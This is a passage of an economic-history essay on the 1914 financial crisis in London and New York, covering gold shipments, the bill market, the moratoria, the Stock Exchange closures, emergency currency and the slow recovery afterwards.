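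Then insurance became unavailable, which removed the upper gold point. Even very expensive insurance would have kept a limit on the exchange rate. If underwriters had charged 5 per cent, a hundred times the usual premium, the upper gold point would have risen to about $5.12 and the merchant's £10,000 would have cost roughly $51,200. Shipping costs alone could have justified a rate of $6.35 only if they had reached 30 per cent of the gold's value.

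This trade had stopped completely, even though delivering gold would have been far more profitable than usual. At $6.35 to the pound, a shipment at the old cost would have earned about $300,000 on each million dollars, compared with a normal profit of $400 to $1,000. Even so, traders would not send uninsured gold across the Atlantic.

Exporters also depended on insurance. American cotton and grain sales to Europe would normally have created new claims on London at that season. Without insurance, and with shipping in disorder, so much grain piled up at the Gulf and Atlantic ports that the railways temporarily refused to carry more to the coast. Exports, the main source of sterling, and gold, the emergency substitute, both travelled by sea and needed the same underwriters, so the loss of insurance cut off both.

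Free trade in gold was also ending. The Russian State Bank stopped exchanging its notes for gold on 27 July, and the central banks of Germany and France followed in the first week of August. New York's banks had no such legal protection, but they were reluctant to ship gold. European investors had sold American shares in huge quantities and wanted the proceeds in sterling, and every gold shipment reduced the reserves the banks needed for lending at home. The city of New York alone had about $80 million in foreign debts due by the end of the year.

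London still paid out gold to anyone who presented a valid claim. More than £4 million of it went abroad between 29 July and 1 August, mostly to France and Belgium. The difficulty was bringing gold to London, so the Bank of England later agreed to accept it in Ottawa.

### The dispute over the joint-stock banks

The argument over responsibility began almost at once. The economist John Maynard Keynes attended the government's talks with the bankers in early August and published his account in the *Economic Journal* in September, later reprinted in *The First World War and Reconstruction* (Keynes, 1978). He began by granting that it was too early to see the events in perspective, but still attacked the joint-stock banks. He thought the public had stayed calm and the danger came from "the banks running on the Bank of England".

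Keynes complained mainly about gold. Before the war, the banks had talked of building up private reserves, which people hoped would support the Bank of England in a crisis. Instead, on Friday 31 July, some banks refused to cash their customers' cheques in gold sovereigns and gave them Bank of England notes. The smallest note was £5, a large sum in 1914 and almost useless for paying wages or holiday expenses, so customers queued at the Bank of England to exchange their notes for coins. Keynes wrote that for a few days a man was better off with £50 in a stocking than in a bank.

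The practice took more gold from the Bank of England than necessary. When a customer changed notes for sovereigns and spent them in a shop, the gold stayed in the country, but the shopkeeper's bank kept the sovereigns he paid in. The Bank of England lost more than £12 million in gold in four days, and only about a third of it went abroad. Its governor, Walter Cunliffe, told ministers on 6 August that the banks were "making themselves over strong". As evidence that the public was calm, Keynes noted that the Post Office Savings Bank had no serious withdrawals from 3 to 6 August, when it was open and the other banks were closed.

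R. G. Hawtrey, a Treasury official, suggested in a confidential memorandum that the banks had a further motive for holding back gold. On 31 July two leading bankers proposed that banks should receive emergency notes in proportion to the gold they deposited with the Bank of England, so a bank with more gold would get more notes. Hawtrey observed that the banks began to hold back gold the same day. The two bankers had already argued for the scheme in public that year, one of them as recently as 22 July, so he thought it possible that the banks expected it to go ahead. The motive is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and frightened bankers would probably have kept their gold anyway.

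Keynes also blamed the banks for calling in their loans to the discount houses and forcing them to take bills to the Bank of England. More generally, he thought the banks had put their own safety, and even their profits, ahead of the City's long-term reputation.

The best defence of the banks begins with their balance sheets. The bank whose balance sheet Withers printed had enough cash to cover about a sixth of its deposits. By Friday such a bank could not sell its £9 million of investments or recover its loans to the Stock Exchange, and it could not be sure of payment on the bills it held. It had also guaranteed £7 million of bills for customers and might have to pay those itself. Withers thought that asking a banker to stay calm in this position was asking him to be "something rather more than human". He added that even with twice as much cash, a banker might have had good reason to feel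 uncomfortable.

Withers was also unsympathetic to the discount houses. They had borrowed at especially low rates because the banks could demand repayment at any time, so they had little right to complain when the banks did. The banks were also within their rights to refuse to pay gold, since Bank of England notes were legal tender, but Withers called the refusal "asking for trouble" because it taught the public to hoard. His own bank gave him gold sovereigns without difficulty, so the criticism doesn't apply to every bank.

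The bankers could also say that they had warned about this danger. 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war, notes that the joint-stock banks had campaigned before 1914 for a larger national gold reserve, and links their reluctance to pay out gold to that concern. British banks were also not the only ones withdrawing money, since foreign banks with branches in London were calling in loans and selling securities in the same week.

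A government survey in August provides some further evidence in the banks' favour, but little about their behaviour in the last week of July, because the government had already stepped in by the time of the survey. Of the 7,310 people who answered, 6,341 said banking facilities were reasonably comparable with those before the war, although 33 of the 75 London bankers who replied said facilities had contracted.

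Another view is that the failure of foreign remittance came first. In Gibson's account, the acceptance houses were in danger because money from abroad was late or had stopped arriving, brokers were in trouble because their foreign clients could not pay for shares, and the later steps followed from these missing payments. Keynes was closer to this position than his attack suggests. *The City of London and the Bank of England, August, 1914* (Keynes, 1914), published in an American journal that November, starts with Britain's position as a creditor and the unpaid foreign debts, and only then turns to the difficulties of the London firms.

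The banks' hoarding of gold cannot have caused the exchange stoppage, though it may have added to the alarm at home. They began refusing gold to customers on 31 July, when most of London's exchange quotations had already been nominal for a day or more. The calls on the discount houses are a more plausible cause, because they began on 27 July and left new bills without buyers. But the acceptance houses refused new business that same day, when the bill market was still working almost normally, so fear of unpaid foreign debts seems to have been enough to make them stop.

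London lenders had helped to cause the failure of remittance, so it is not a complete explanation either. They had been calling their money home since at least 24 July, and each recall increased the number of foreigners looking for sterling. The Bank's history says that the money market "was paralysed by its own action". This seems fair, although its author was hardly neutral in a quarrel between the Bank of England and the joint-stock banks, and relied heavily on Keynes and Hawtrey. NatWest Group, which descends from some of those banks, takes a milder view, saying that calling in loans, refusing new guarantees and paying in notes prevented major failures, but that the crisis kept deepening.

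Both parts of that statement can be true, because most of the damaging steps made sense for the firm that took them:

| Who acted | Step | Benefit to the firm | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| London lenders | Recalled money from abroad | More cash at home | Foreign debtors needed more sterling |
| Acceptance houses | Refused new bills | No new debts they might have to pay themselves | Debtors lost sterling they needed for old bills |
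| Joint-stock banks | Called in short loans | Cash ready for depositors | Discount houses stopped buying bills |
| Stock exchanges abroad | Closed | Local prices stopped falling | Sellers moved to London |
| Some joint-stock banks | Paid customers in notes | Kept their gold | The Bank of England lost gold and the public took fright |

Withers explained the problem by pointing out that London's lenders were many separate firms, each with its own debts to meet. A single bank that had lent to the whole world would have seen that its customers could repay old loans only with new ones, and would have had good reason to keep lending.

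An acceptance house that guaranteed new bills on 28 July would have carried their whole risk, but the sterling they created could have gone to any debtor, including its competitors' clients. In the 1906 ledgers the twenty largest guarantors together had less than 38 per cent of the market, so an average firm among them had under 2 per cent. If the new sterling had spread evenly, about £2 of every £100 would have come back to the house that took the risk. Because business was so dispersed, the market could survive the loss of any one firm, but each firm had very little reason to keep the market open.

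The Bank of England was large enough to think differently from the banks. According to the discount houses, on Saturday 1 August it refused for a time to lend them what the banks had called in, hoping that the banks would then have to stop calling in loans. The Bank soon gave way and resumed lending, and the banks reportedly returned a little of the money to the discount houses that day.

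## The emergency measures in London and New York

On Saturday 1 August 1914 the Bank of England was close to the legal limit on its lending. An Act of 1844 restricted the notes it could issue without gold behind them, and its reserve was running out. Following a procedure established in earlier panics, the Bank asked the government for permission to exceed the limit. The Prime Minister and the Chancellor of the Exchequer agreed the same day, as long as the Bank charged at least 10 per cent. Soon after midday the Bank raised Bank rate, its official lending rate, to 10 per cent, up from 3 per cent on Wednesday.

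The permission kept cash flowing to the discount houses, but they had to borrow at a heavy loss. A house that had bought a three-month bill for about £3,000 at the old market rate of 2.5 per cent expected to earn roughly £19 on it. Borrowing the same sum for three months at 10 per cent cost £75. Keynes called the increase a mistake because it alarmed the public and the discount houses and could not attract gold from abroad that week, as a high rate normally would. The Bank of England's internal history gives the traditional reply that a high rate keeps away borrowers who can wait, and adds that the Bank had already charged some borrowers 10 per cent or more on Friday. This defence is weak for the discount houses, which had to borrow whatever the rate once the banks had called in their loans. The Bank cut the rate to 6 per cent on Thursday 6 August and to 5 per cent two days later.

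### Time to pay

Monday 3 August was already a bank holiday, and the government kept the banks shut until Friday. Depositors could not withdraw their money during the extra three days, which gave officials time to work out further measures and printers time to produce new banknotes. The banks reopened with little excitement, and customers reportedly paid in more than they took out. The Bank of England's reserve fell that day to £1.9 million, its lowest point, partly because the government had drawn £3.6 million during the holiday.

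The moratorium on bills had begun on Sunday 2 August. It let an acceptance house postpone payment for one month, with interest at Bank rate, on any bill it had accepted before 4 August. Under internal Bank of England instructions, staff returned the bill marked "Refer to Acceptor", and the holder had to present it again at once so that the acceptance house could sign for the later date.

The delay saved many acceptance houses from bankruptcy, but the holders of their bills had to wait for payment. A discount house expecting £3,000 on 5 August would get nothing until 5 September, and it still owed the bank that had lent it the money. Brown describes a financial system clogged with "moratorium" bills.

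The banks then wanted protection too, because their depositors could demand cash while much of what the banks owned was frozen. The general moratorium of 6 August postponed most other payments and allowed banks to refuse cheques. Gibson lists several exceptions, including wages, debts of up to £5 and payments by government departments.

Cunliffe, the Bank's governor, thought the general moratorium unnecessary and damaging to the country's credit. The case for it was weaker than for the first moratorium. Acceptance houses owed fixed sums on fixed dates and had no way of collecting the money, whereas the banks feared a run that had not happened. The general moratorium also protected people who could have paid. When the government asked some 8,000 businesses whether to extend it, bankers, stockbrokers, discount brokers and export merchants voted heavily in favour, and it lasted until 4 November.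 An Act of 31 August was more selective. Creditors had to ask a court before enforcing a debt, and debtors got relief only if they showed that the war had made payment impossible.

The new banknotes dealt with the banks' fear more directly. The Treasury issued notes for £1 and 10 shillings, small enough for wages and shopping, and offered to lend each bank an amount equal to 20 per cent of its deposits, or £225 million in all. The banks borrowed about £13 million at first and had repaid nearly all of it by the end of September. The Chancellor, David Lloyd George, told the Commons on 27 November that merely knowing the notes were available had given confidence (Hansard, *Government War Obligations Bill*). He was defending his own policy, but the small sum borrowed supports his claim.

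The bankers wanted to pay about 3 per cent interest on these loans, the rate they gave depositors. Cunliffe, for the Bank of England, insisted on Bank rate. Otherwise the discount houses could have borrowed cheaply through the banks to repay the Bank of England, and it would have lost control of interest rates. He won, but the bankers got a lower Bank rate in return.

Many bankers had also wanted to stop exchanging notes for gold. The government refused, and anyone could still exchange a new note for a gold coin at the Bank of England. By 26 August the Bank held more gold than it had a year earlier.

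### The old bills

None of these measures created a buyer for bills of exchange. On 13 August the government announced that the Bank of England would buy approved bills accepted before 4 August, at Bank rate and "without recourse" to the seller. A discount house that sold a bill normally remained liable as an endorser, but it could now sell to the Bank with no further liability. The Treasury guaranteed the Bank against loss. An acceptance house that could not pay on the due date could postpone payment by paying interest at 2 percentage points above Bank rate.

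The Bank also widened the range of bills it would accept. Anson and colleagues found that it bought about 90 per cent of those offered in August. Richard Roberts estimates that by the end of the month it held up to 40 per cent of all the bills in the City. It bought £120 million of bills under the guarantee.

Lloyd George said the Treasury had neither the staff nor the training to judge which bills were good enough, so a committee at the Bank decided. It accepted bills from over 300 of about 400 applicants. Lloyd George had once asked an expert how to tell a good bill from a bad one, and the expert answered, "By smelling it." Sir Arthur Markham, a member of Parliament, complained that the Bank had refused most of the bills of a financier named Crisp while helping the great acceptance houses that were his rivals. Lloyd George replied that the committee had only one member from an acceptance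 house, a man whose business did not compete with the others. Even so, the Bank asked for no security from the firms it already knew and trusted, and a newcomer was bound to find it hard to earn the same trust.

The purchases gave banks and discount houses a great deal of cash. Deposits at the Bank of England rose from £68 million on 5 August to £162 million on 2 September. Yet hardly any new bills appeared, because lack of cash had been only part of the problem. The acceptance houses still owed the money on the old bills, and so did the merchants who had drawn them and most of the firms that had endorsed them. Lloyd George explained that none of them wanted to take on new liabilities while they still had the old ones.

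The government considered guaranteeing all new British acceptances itself, but decided against it because it would have needed to judge merchants all over the world, and only the acceptance houses had the agents and the knowledge to do that. Instead it tried to get the houses working again.

Under the scheme announced on 5 September, the Bank of England lent acceptance houses the money to pay their old bills when the bills fell due. Payment released the drawers and endorsers from liability. The acceptance houses still had to collect what they could from their clients and pass it on to the Bank, and they owed interest on the loans at 2 percentage points above Bank rate. The Bank would wait until one year after the end of the war for anything they could not collect.

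The responsibility for an old bill therefore changed in stages:

| Position | Firm that sold the bill to the Bank | Drawer and earlier endorsers | Acceptance house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | Liable | Liable | Had to pay on the due date |
| From 2 August | Liable | Liable | Could pay a month late |
| From 13 August | Released | Liable | Could postpone again, at a higher rate |
| From 5 September | Released | Released when the Bank's loan paid the bill | Owed the Bank, until a year after the war |

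It was probably also essential that the Bank agreed to rank its claim on an acceptance house behind debts from new business. A house might, for example, have capital of £300,000 and clients in Russia and Germany who owed it £500,000 and could not pay. Nobody would normally trust a new guarantee from such a house, because a new creditor would have to share whatever was left with the old ones. After 5 September, a buyer of its new three-month bill would be due for payment long before the Bank could ask for its £500,000, and would rank ahead of the Bank if the house failed.

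The bill market responded quickly. Until then the published interest rate for three-month bills had been a nominal 4 to 5 per cent. By the middle of September it was 3 per cent, and the joint-stock banks had agreed to help finance new bills on similar terms.

Some exporters fell outside the scheme because they had never used bills. Cotton manufacturers in Bolton sold a great deal to Germany by sending an invoice and waiting for a cheque, so they held nothing that the Bank could buy. From 3 November, an exporter in this position could borrow half of what a foreign customer owed if a local bank agreed to bear a quarter of any loss. This share was meant to give the local bank, which knew the exporter, a reason to check the debt. By 27 November, exporters had applied for only £16,000.

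The government also wanted to stop banks dumping the securities that stockbrokers had pledged for loans. Under an agreement of 31 October, the banks promised not to demand repayment of these loans until a year after the war. In exchange, other lenders to the Stock Exchange could borrow 60 per cent of what they were owed, but they took only £520,000. Like the new banknotes, this offer seems to have worked mostly by being available. By contrast, the Bank had to buy £120 million of old bills.

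All this lending helped make money so plentiful that the average interest rate on short loans in the second half of 1914 was lower than the rate banks were paying their depositors. By the end of the year prices were about 9 per cent higher than in July. The Bank's history also attributes the increase to gold imports and government borrowing, so the bill purchases explain only part of it. Keynes argued in December that the government should have made the old bills saleable without having the Bank buy so many.

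### How much the Bank lent the acceptance houses

Brown puts the September loans at £60,386,000, while Anson and colleagues put them at roughly £74 million. The two figures probably describe the same lending at different dates.

Brown's figure comes from Lloyd George's speech of 27 November 1914, when the scheme was less than three months old. Lloyd George gave it as the amount lent so far and mentioned another £12.5 million of bills that were "still running", meaning not yet due. If the acceptance houses had needed loans for all of those bills, the total would have reached £72.9 million. *Sundry Banking Offices and the Branches*, another part of the Bank of England's internal history, records that between 8 October 1914 and 27 January 1915 the Bank opened 312 accounts for acceptors who needed loans. Lending therefore continued for two months after the speech. A six-month bill accepted in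 late July would have fallen due at about the time the last account opened.

The larger figure comes from a note the Bank's Discount Office wrote in 1938, long after the lending ended. This leaves about £1 million unexplained, or more if some of the remaining bills needed no loan. The £74 million figure is better for the whole scheme.

Adding these loans to the £120 million of purchases would largely be double counting, because the Bank already held most of the bills that the loans paid off. The loans largely turned a short-term debt to the Bank into a long-term one. In October and November, about £70 million of bills left the Bank's balance sheet and loans of a similar amount replaced them.

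The distinction also affects how serious the failure of remittance looks. Brown estimates that £300 million to £350 million of bills were outstanding and infers that at least two-thirds were repaid in the regular way. He subtracts the £120 million that the Bank bought, but a discount house could sell the Bank a good bill simply because it wanted cash. The £74 million of loans is a closer measure of what the acceptance houses could not pay when it fell due. That is 21 to 25 per cent of Brown's estimate, so the houses paid at least three-quarters of the bills without a loan, though many of them late. Lloyd George expected about £50 million to remain unpaid until after the war, much of it owed by Russians.

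### Closing the New York Stock Exchange

The United States had no working central bank in August 1914. Congress had created the Federal Reserve the previous December, but its banks did not open until November. The Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, had to deal with the risk that foreigners would take gold out of the country and Americans would take cash out of the banks.

Silber (2007), in *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914*, shows how large the first danger was. British investors owned about $3 billion of American railway shares and bonds, which they could sell quickly in New York. They could then exchange the dollars for gold, and most of that gold would have come from the New York banks, which had reserves of $308 million. If the British had sold 5 per cent of their holdings,

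$3,000 million × 0.05 = $150 million

of gold could have left, or 49 per cent of the reserves.

The calculation assumes that the shares kept their price and that the sellers took all their money in gold. If prices had fallen by half, the British would have had to sell 10 per cent to do the same damage. That was still not much to sell in a panic, and other foreigners owned at least another $1 billion.

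The Exchange closed on 31 July and stayed closed for more than four months. Foreign owners could no longer easily sell American shares for the dollars they needed to claim gold. Silber regards the closure as a form of capital control, a restriction on moving money out of a country. McAdoo could have stopped paying gold altogether, but he thought this would harm America's reputation as a debtor too much.

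Accounts differ on who decided to close the New York Stock Exchange. In *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914*, Noble (1915), the Exchange's president, insists that it acted "without either assistance or compulsion from any outside influence". He describes an evening of telegrams from frightened brokers and a meeting on Friday morning attended by 36 of the 42 governors. The leading bankers, meeting in another office, had sent no decision by a quarter to ten, so the governors stopped waiting and voted to close, finishing four minutes before trading was due to start. According to Silber, McAdoo asked the Exchange to close. In an interview with Sternbusiness, the magazine of New York University's business school, Silber says the government presented the decision to the public as the Exchange's own.

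Noble was in the room, but he also wanted to show that brokers could govern themselves, and he was mainly answering critics who claimed that the banks had forced the closure. McAdoo may well have asked for something the governors already intended to do, though their motives could have differed. In Noble's account the governors feared a collapse in prices, whereas Silber thinks gold was the reason. The length of the closure favours Silber, since the Exchange closed for only two days after the crash of 1929. So do prices in the unofficial market in New Street, next to the Exchange, where Brown says shares sold only somewhat below their July prices. But that was a cash market where Europeans found it difficult to sell, so it doesn't show what would have happened to prices if they had been able to.

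Closing the exchange also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Noble points out that sound firms want to enforce their contracts quickly in bad times, and that a closed exchange makes them share the risks of weaker firms. Investors who needed money could not easily sell. Banks that were short of cash could no longer call in loans secured on shares, as they normally did. The closure therefore protected the country's gold but made a shortage of cash at home more likely.

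### Emergency currency

American banks normally had to deposit government bonds with the Treasury as security for the notes they issued. By the summer of 1914 they had issued as many notes as the supply of bonds allowed. The Aldrich-Vreeland Act, which Congress had passed in 1908 after the panic of 1907, made an exception for emergencies. A bank could deposit municipal bonds with the Treasury, or other securities and business loans with a local association of banks, and receive new notes in return. The Act was due to expire on 30 June 1914, a month before the crisis, but Congress had extended it for a year.

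McAdoo put the Act into effect on 4 August. After that, each bank decided when to ask for notes and how many to take, provided it had the security and paid a tax on them. Silber thinks this was the arrangement's main strength, because cash went to the banks that needed it without an official having to identify them. In 1907 banks had settled debts among themselves with certificates from their local clearing house, but these were of little use in another city or in a shop. The emergency notes looked like ordinary banknotes, and people everywhere accepted them.

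Banks took about $370 million to $380 million of the notes, according to the Bank of England's history. The amount of money in the country, meaning bank deposits plus the cash held by the public, developed very differently from 1907:

| Period | Money at the start | Money at the end | Change | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September to 31 December 1907 | $11,374m | $11,044m | −2.9% | −11.6% |
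| 31 July to 31 October 1914 | $16,135m | $16,532m | +2.5% | +9.8% |

In 1907 the public withdrew cash from the banks, and the banks built up their own reserves instead of lending. In 1914 the banks never stopped exchanging deposits for cash. But the Exchange had also closed in 1914, and foreigners could not take gold as freely, so the difference cannot be attributed to the notes alone. Silber calls the comparison suggestive but not conclusive.

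For more direct evidence he looks at an announcement McAdoo made in 1913. That spring, businessmen were worried about President Wilson's plan to cut tariffs, and Wilson suspected his opponents of wanting a panic they could blame on him. On 11 June, after the stock market had closed, McAdoo said he would not hesitate to issue emergency notes to any bank that qualified. The next day railway shares rose by more than 2.5 per cent and industrial shares by more than 3 per cent. Both rises were about four times the standard deviation of daily changes in the first half of that year, a measure of their normal size, which was 0.61 per cent for railways and 0.78 per cent for industrials.

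No bank asked for any notes. The official who supervised the national banks had predicted in 1907 that none would ask until it was desperate, because asking would be an admission of weakness. Other people had feared that the offer itself might start a panic, and the rise in share prices is good evidence against that. The rise is weaker evidence about the notes themselves than Silber suggests, because investors may have been responding to a sign that the government would help in general, and one day in June 1913 cannot show how the notes would work in a real crisis. In August 1914 looking weak mattered less, perhaps because so many banks needed cash at once that asking for it no longer singled out an unsound bank.

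Inflation was also a danger. Silber argues that McAdoo avoided it because people wanted to hold more cash during the crisis and because he had a plan for ending the emergency, which depended on selling more American goods abroad.

### Paying London from New York

McAdoo's measures protected American banks but did not give American debtors any sterling. On 3 September he set up the Bureau of War Risk Insurance, a government office that insured cargoes against war losses. Once the cotton and grain held up in America could sail, European buyers would have to pay for them, and American debtors could use the exporters' claims on London to settle their debts there. This remedy was slow because the crops had to cross the ocean before they earned anything.

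Britain's general moratorium made it harder for Americans to pay their debts in London. It let many people in Britain postpone what they owed, but it did not cover debts that foreigners owed to British creditors. Suppose an American firm owed £10,000 in London and was due to receive £10,000 from a customer there. In July it could have used one sum to pay the other. In August the customer could wait, and the American firm had to find about $50,000 elsewhere, although it owed nothing on balance. Brown says this contributed substantially to the difficulty of paying London. It also made Americans indignant, because London was asking them for gold while withholding money it owed them.

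Moratoria in other countries had similar effects. At least fifteen countries besides Britain had one, including France, Russia and Brazil, as well as neutral Italy, Sweden and Switzerland. Each gave local debtors more time to pay, which delayed payments that creditors abroad were counting on. London had declared its first moratorium because money was not arriving from abroad, and the foreign moratoria delayed still more of it. The closure in New York also kept money from reaching Britain, since British investors who needed cash could no longer sell their American shares there.

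New York bankers proposed providing credit in New York to a foreign country's banks in exchange for credit in that country, so that neither side needed to move gold. Such exchanges worked with Italy, Switzerland and Austria, but long negotiations with Britain failed, and Britain insisted on gold.

The bankers could still say that shipping gold across the Atlantic was too dangerous. On 12 August the Bank of England removed this excuse by agreeing to treat gold delivered to the Canadian finance department in Ottawa as if it had arrived in London. New York banks could now send gold by train, which made shipments possible again without marine insurance. This repaired the old limit on the exchange rate more directly than any other measure. The first delivery came the same day from Kidder, Peabody & Co. of Boston. By the middle of December Ottawa had received 288 consignments worth $104 million,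 some of them in Japanese coin.

The gold strengthened the Bank of England and weakened the reserves of the American banks, which had been responding to the threat of gold losses with an informal embargo on gold exports. Silber's claim that the United States stayed on the gold standard throughout is accurate in the sense that the Treasury never stopped honouring its promise to pay gold. For some weeks, however, the banks were very reluctant to let gold leave the country.

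Bankers met in New York on 1 September to find an orderly way to pay sterling debts. They agreed on a gold fund of $100 million, with 55 per cent from banks outside the city. The fund would first use whatever bills on London were available and ship gold only to cover the rest. Nobody could take gold from it to profit from the exchange rate. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve Board approved the plan on 21 September. A separate group of banks, led by J. P. Morgan Jr., lent New York's city government funds to meet its own large sterling debts.

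The fund exported only $18.3 million. By the time it was fully working, London was guaranteeing new bills again and the war had begun to increase demand for American goods, so sterling was becoming easier to find. Some debtors may also have stopped rushing to buy sterling once they knew the fund would supply it, though nobody can separate this effect from the others.

By running the fund, its organisers acquired an almost complete list of what Americans owed abroad and when, which no banker had in July. Estimates of the trade debts due by the end of the year had ranged from $130 million to $450 million. A bank knew its own customers' debts but had to guess at everyone else's, which gave it a good reason to keep any sterling it had. The fund's rules probably brought the information out, because the organisers had to learn who owed what in order to restrict gold to genuine debts. Brown writes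 that they obtained "virtually complete knowledge" of the debts that had to pass through the dollar-sterling exchange. They could predict almost to the day when the pound would return to par in New York.

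## How long each part took to recover and what never returned

The pound was back at par in New York by December 1914, about four months after foreign exchange dealing stopped. By then London's acceptance houses were guaranteeing new bills, and share trading had resumed on the New York Stock Exchange. But much of the pre-war system never came back, so how long the recovery took depends on what counts as recovery.

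Recovery can mean that dealing resumes, even if few people take part and officials control the price. It can also mean that the price or the volume of business returns to its normal range. In the strongest sense, it means that the same kinds of firms do the same work under the same rules as before. When an AI provider reports that an outage is over, it usually means only that requests are getting answers again.

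### When dealing resumed

The dates on which dealing resumed are fairly well documented:

| Part of the system | Stopped | Resumed | Time out | Limits that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of old bills | 30 July | 13 August | 2 weeks | The Bank of England bought them under a Treasury guarantee |
| London rates for China | 30 July | After 21 August | 3 weeks | |
| London rates for India and Argentina | 31 July | After 25 August | 3½ weeks | No rates in New York through September |
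| London rates for Brazil | 31 July | After 4 September | 5 weeks | No rates in New York through September |
| New bills | 27 July | Mid-September | 7 weeks | Acceptance houses still owed money on old bills |
| Payment of most debts in Britain | 6 August | 4 November | 13 weeks | Courts could still delay some debts |
| Pound within the gold points in New York | 27 July | 11 November | 15 weeks | Fell below its normal range in February 1915 |
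| New York Stock Exchange | 31 July | 28 November (bonds) to 15 December (all shares) | 17 to 20 weeks | Minimum prices until 1 April 1915 |
| London Stock Exchange | 31 July | 4 January 1915 | 22 weeks | Cash only, with some minimum prices until 3 July 1916 |

Some accounts give other dates, usually because they count a different stage of the same reopening. Silber dates the reopening of the New York Stock Exchange to 12 December, when members could trade a limited list of shares with little international market. Noble records that bonds had returned to the trading floor two weeks earlier and that the remaining shares followed on 15 December.

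In London, brokers could trade certain leading stocks for cash from 14 September, according to *The Stock Exchange*, a chapter of the Bank of England's history of the Second World War. The chapter gives both 4 and 5 January for the general reopening, but The Spectator (1915) had announced it for 4 January. Brown says the general moratorium lasted two months, but the Bank of England chronology and Withers both end it on 4 November, after an extension.

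Roberts writes in *The unknown financial crisis of 1914* that for six weeks in August and early September every stock exchange in the world was closed, except those in New Zealand and Tokyo and a mining exchange in Denver. This seems slightly too strong, since the Bank's chronology says the Paris exchange didn't close until 3 September. The Paris exchange reopened on 7 December.

A currency could also be tradable in one city and not in another. London dealers had real prices for Indian and Argentine money by the end of August, but Brown found no New York quotations for Bombay or Buenos Aires in August or September.

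The stock exchanges took longest to recover because people had to decide when to reopen them, so they were not necessarily the most damaged. From 12 August, members in New York could trade through the Exchange's clearing house at or above July's closing prices. Anyone willing to take less could sell in New Street, where U.S. Steel at one point traded ten dollars or more below its July close. A leading private banker told Noble's committee that reopening depended on the balance of trade, because foreign selling would do little harm once American exports covered what the country owed Europe.

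Exports grew quickly in the autumn, and New Street prices climbed back to the official level. On Monday 14 December the clearing house could hardly cope with the number of orders, and the next morning the committee moved all the remaining shares to the trading floor. Critics then said the committee could have opened the stock exchange sooner and had an "obsession" with foreign selling. Sir George Paish, who had come from London to negotiate over the foreign exchange problem, had advised on 23 November that the stock exchange could open at once. Some members had at first distrusted his optimism because he was there to collect Britain's debts. Noble replied that nobody had heard from the critics while the outcome was in doubt.

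Investors in London could not always sell their securities after the exchange reopened. As interest rates rose, many of the minimum prices became nominal because buyers would not pay that much, and the Bank's chapter describes how this could halt trading. Borrowers who could not sell their securities could not easily repay the loans secured on them.

### Three months at a normal price

Silber dates the pound's fall below the gold export point to 11 November 1914, when American gold exports ceased, and he treats this as the end of the threat to American finance. The pound kept falling, and the Bank of England's *Foreign Exchanges* records that it dropped below its normal range early in February 1915. On 18 February the Bank arranged for J. P. Morgan & Co. and two other New York banks to quietly buy up to $10 million of sterling bills to hold the rate at $4.82, which was below the lower gold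 point of about $4.84 that Officer estimates.

The pound's price in dollars went from far too high to too low, with about three months at a normal level in between. In July 1914 Americans could not find enough pounds, and by February 1915 Britain was struggling to find enough dollars to pay for its wartime imports. Anyone who checked only the exchange rate in December would have thought the market had fully recovered, when the shortage of pounds was actually giving way to a shortage of dollars.

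The volume of foreign lending did not recover during 1914. Brown's monthly figures show that foreign borrowers sought £146.9 million in London in the first seven months of the year and £3.2 million in the last five, a 97 per cent fall in the monthly average. The Treasury controlled new issues of securities from January 1915, and the government did not withdraw its restrictions on capital movements until August 1919. Lending fell because the market had broken down, and it stayed low partly because of these restrictions.

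### The bill, the centre and gold

The market in bills of exchange reopened within weeks, but Anson and colleagues conclude that it never fully recovered. In April 1915 the Treasury began continuously selling Treasury bills, a form of short-term government debt, to help pay for the war. By the end of the war, they had replaced bills of exchange as the City's benchmark. Discount houses could adapt by buying Treasury bills instead. That did not help acceptance houses, because investors did not need a private firm to guarantee the government's debts. The Baring Archive's *Barings and the First World War* describes Barings, one of the leading acceptance houses, as "a changed firm" in 1918 that had to re-establish its business.

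The international market for trade finance lasted longer. Accominotti and Ugolini write that it changed considerably after the First World War, then disintegrated during the interwar years and under the fixed exchange rates that followed the Second World War. Bankers rebuilt it after 1970, but as a decentralised market with no equivalent of pre-1914 London.

London had also lost its position as the single centre for international payments. Before the war, Brown writes, someone in the small town of Ged, Louisiana, could pay for a Kashmir shawl through London. New York already cleared payments for the whole United States, but it relied on London for many of its dealings with other countries. The war left what Brown calls "a disintegrated situation", in which the pound was no longer dominant worldwide and the dollar had not replaced it.

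Gold moved less and less freely as the war went on. In December 1916 the British government asked insurers not to cover gold shipments from neutral countries, whereas in 1914 insurance had disappeared without anyone intending it. The United States required licences for gold exports from September 1917 until June 1919. Britain stopped supporting the pound against the dollar on 19 March 1919 and banned gold exports on 1 April. By February 1920 an ounce of gold cost 127s 6d in London, about 50% more than its pre-war price of roughly 85s.

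Britain returned to gold in April 1925 at the pre-war rate, and the gold points once more limited the exchange rate. But the Bank of England sold gold only in bars of about 400 ounces, worth some £1,700 each, and people could no longer exchange an ordinary banknote for a sovereign. The restored system lasted until September 1931, when the government suspended gold payments after heavy withdrawals from London, and Britain never went back to the gold standard.

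Capital markets as a whole took much longer to recover. *The Great Depression as a Watershed* (Obstfeld and Taylor, 1998) describes the years from about 1870 to 1914 as a peak in the free movement of capital, labour and goods. According to MoneyWeek's *12 December 1914*, foreign-owned assets rose from 7 per cent of world output in 1870 to 18 per cent in 1914. Capelle and Pellegrino put the world's external assets and liabilities together at 50 per cent of output in 1970 and more than 300 per cent by 2019. Assets alone would be about half of that, 25 per cent and over 150 per cent, because each country's foreign assets are liabilities of other countries.

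The two sets of figures suggest that cross-border investment had passed its 1914 level by about 1970, but they may not cover the same countries or assets, so they cannot give an exact date. Legal freedom to invest across borders returned later still. *The global capital market reconsidered* (Obstfeld, 2021) links the gradual removal of barriers to the end of the post-war system of fixed exchange rates in 1973.

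Economists often explain this long gap with a trilemma. A government can choose only two of three things: a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital, and interest rates set to suit its own economy. Under the gold standard, most governments gave up control of interest rates. After the Depression they wanted that control, so when they fixed exchange rates after the Second World War, they restricted capital movement instead. On this explanation, governments deliberately kept capital markets apart for decades, long after work to repair the damage of 1914 had ended.

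### Strength or disaster

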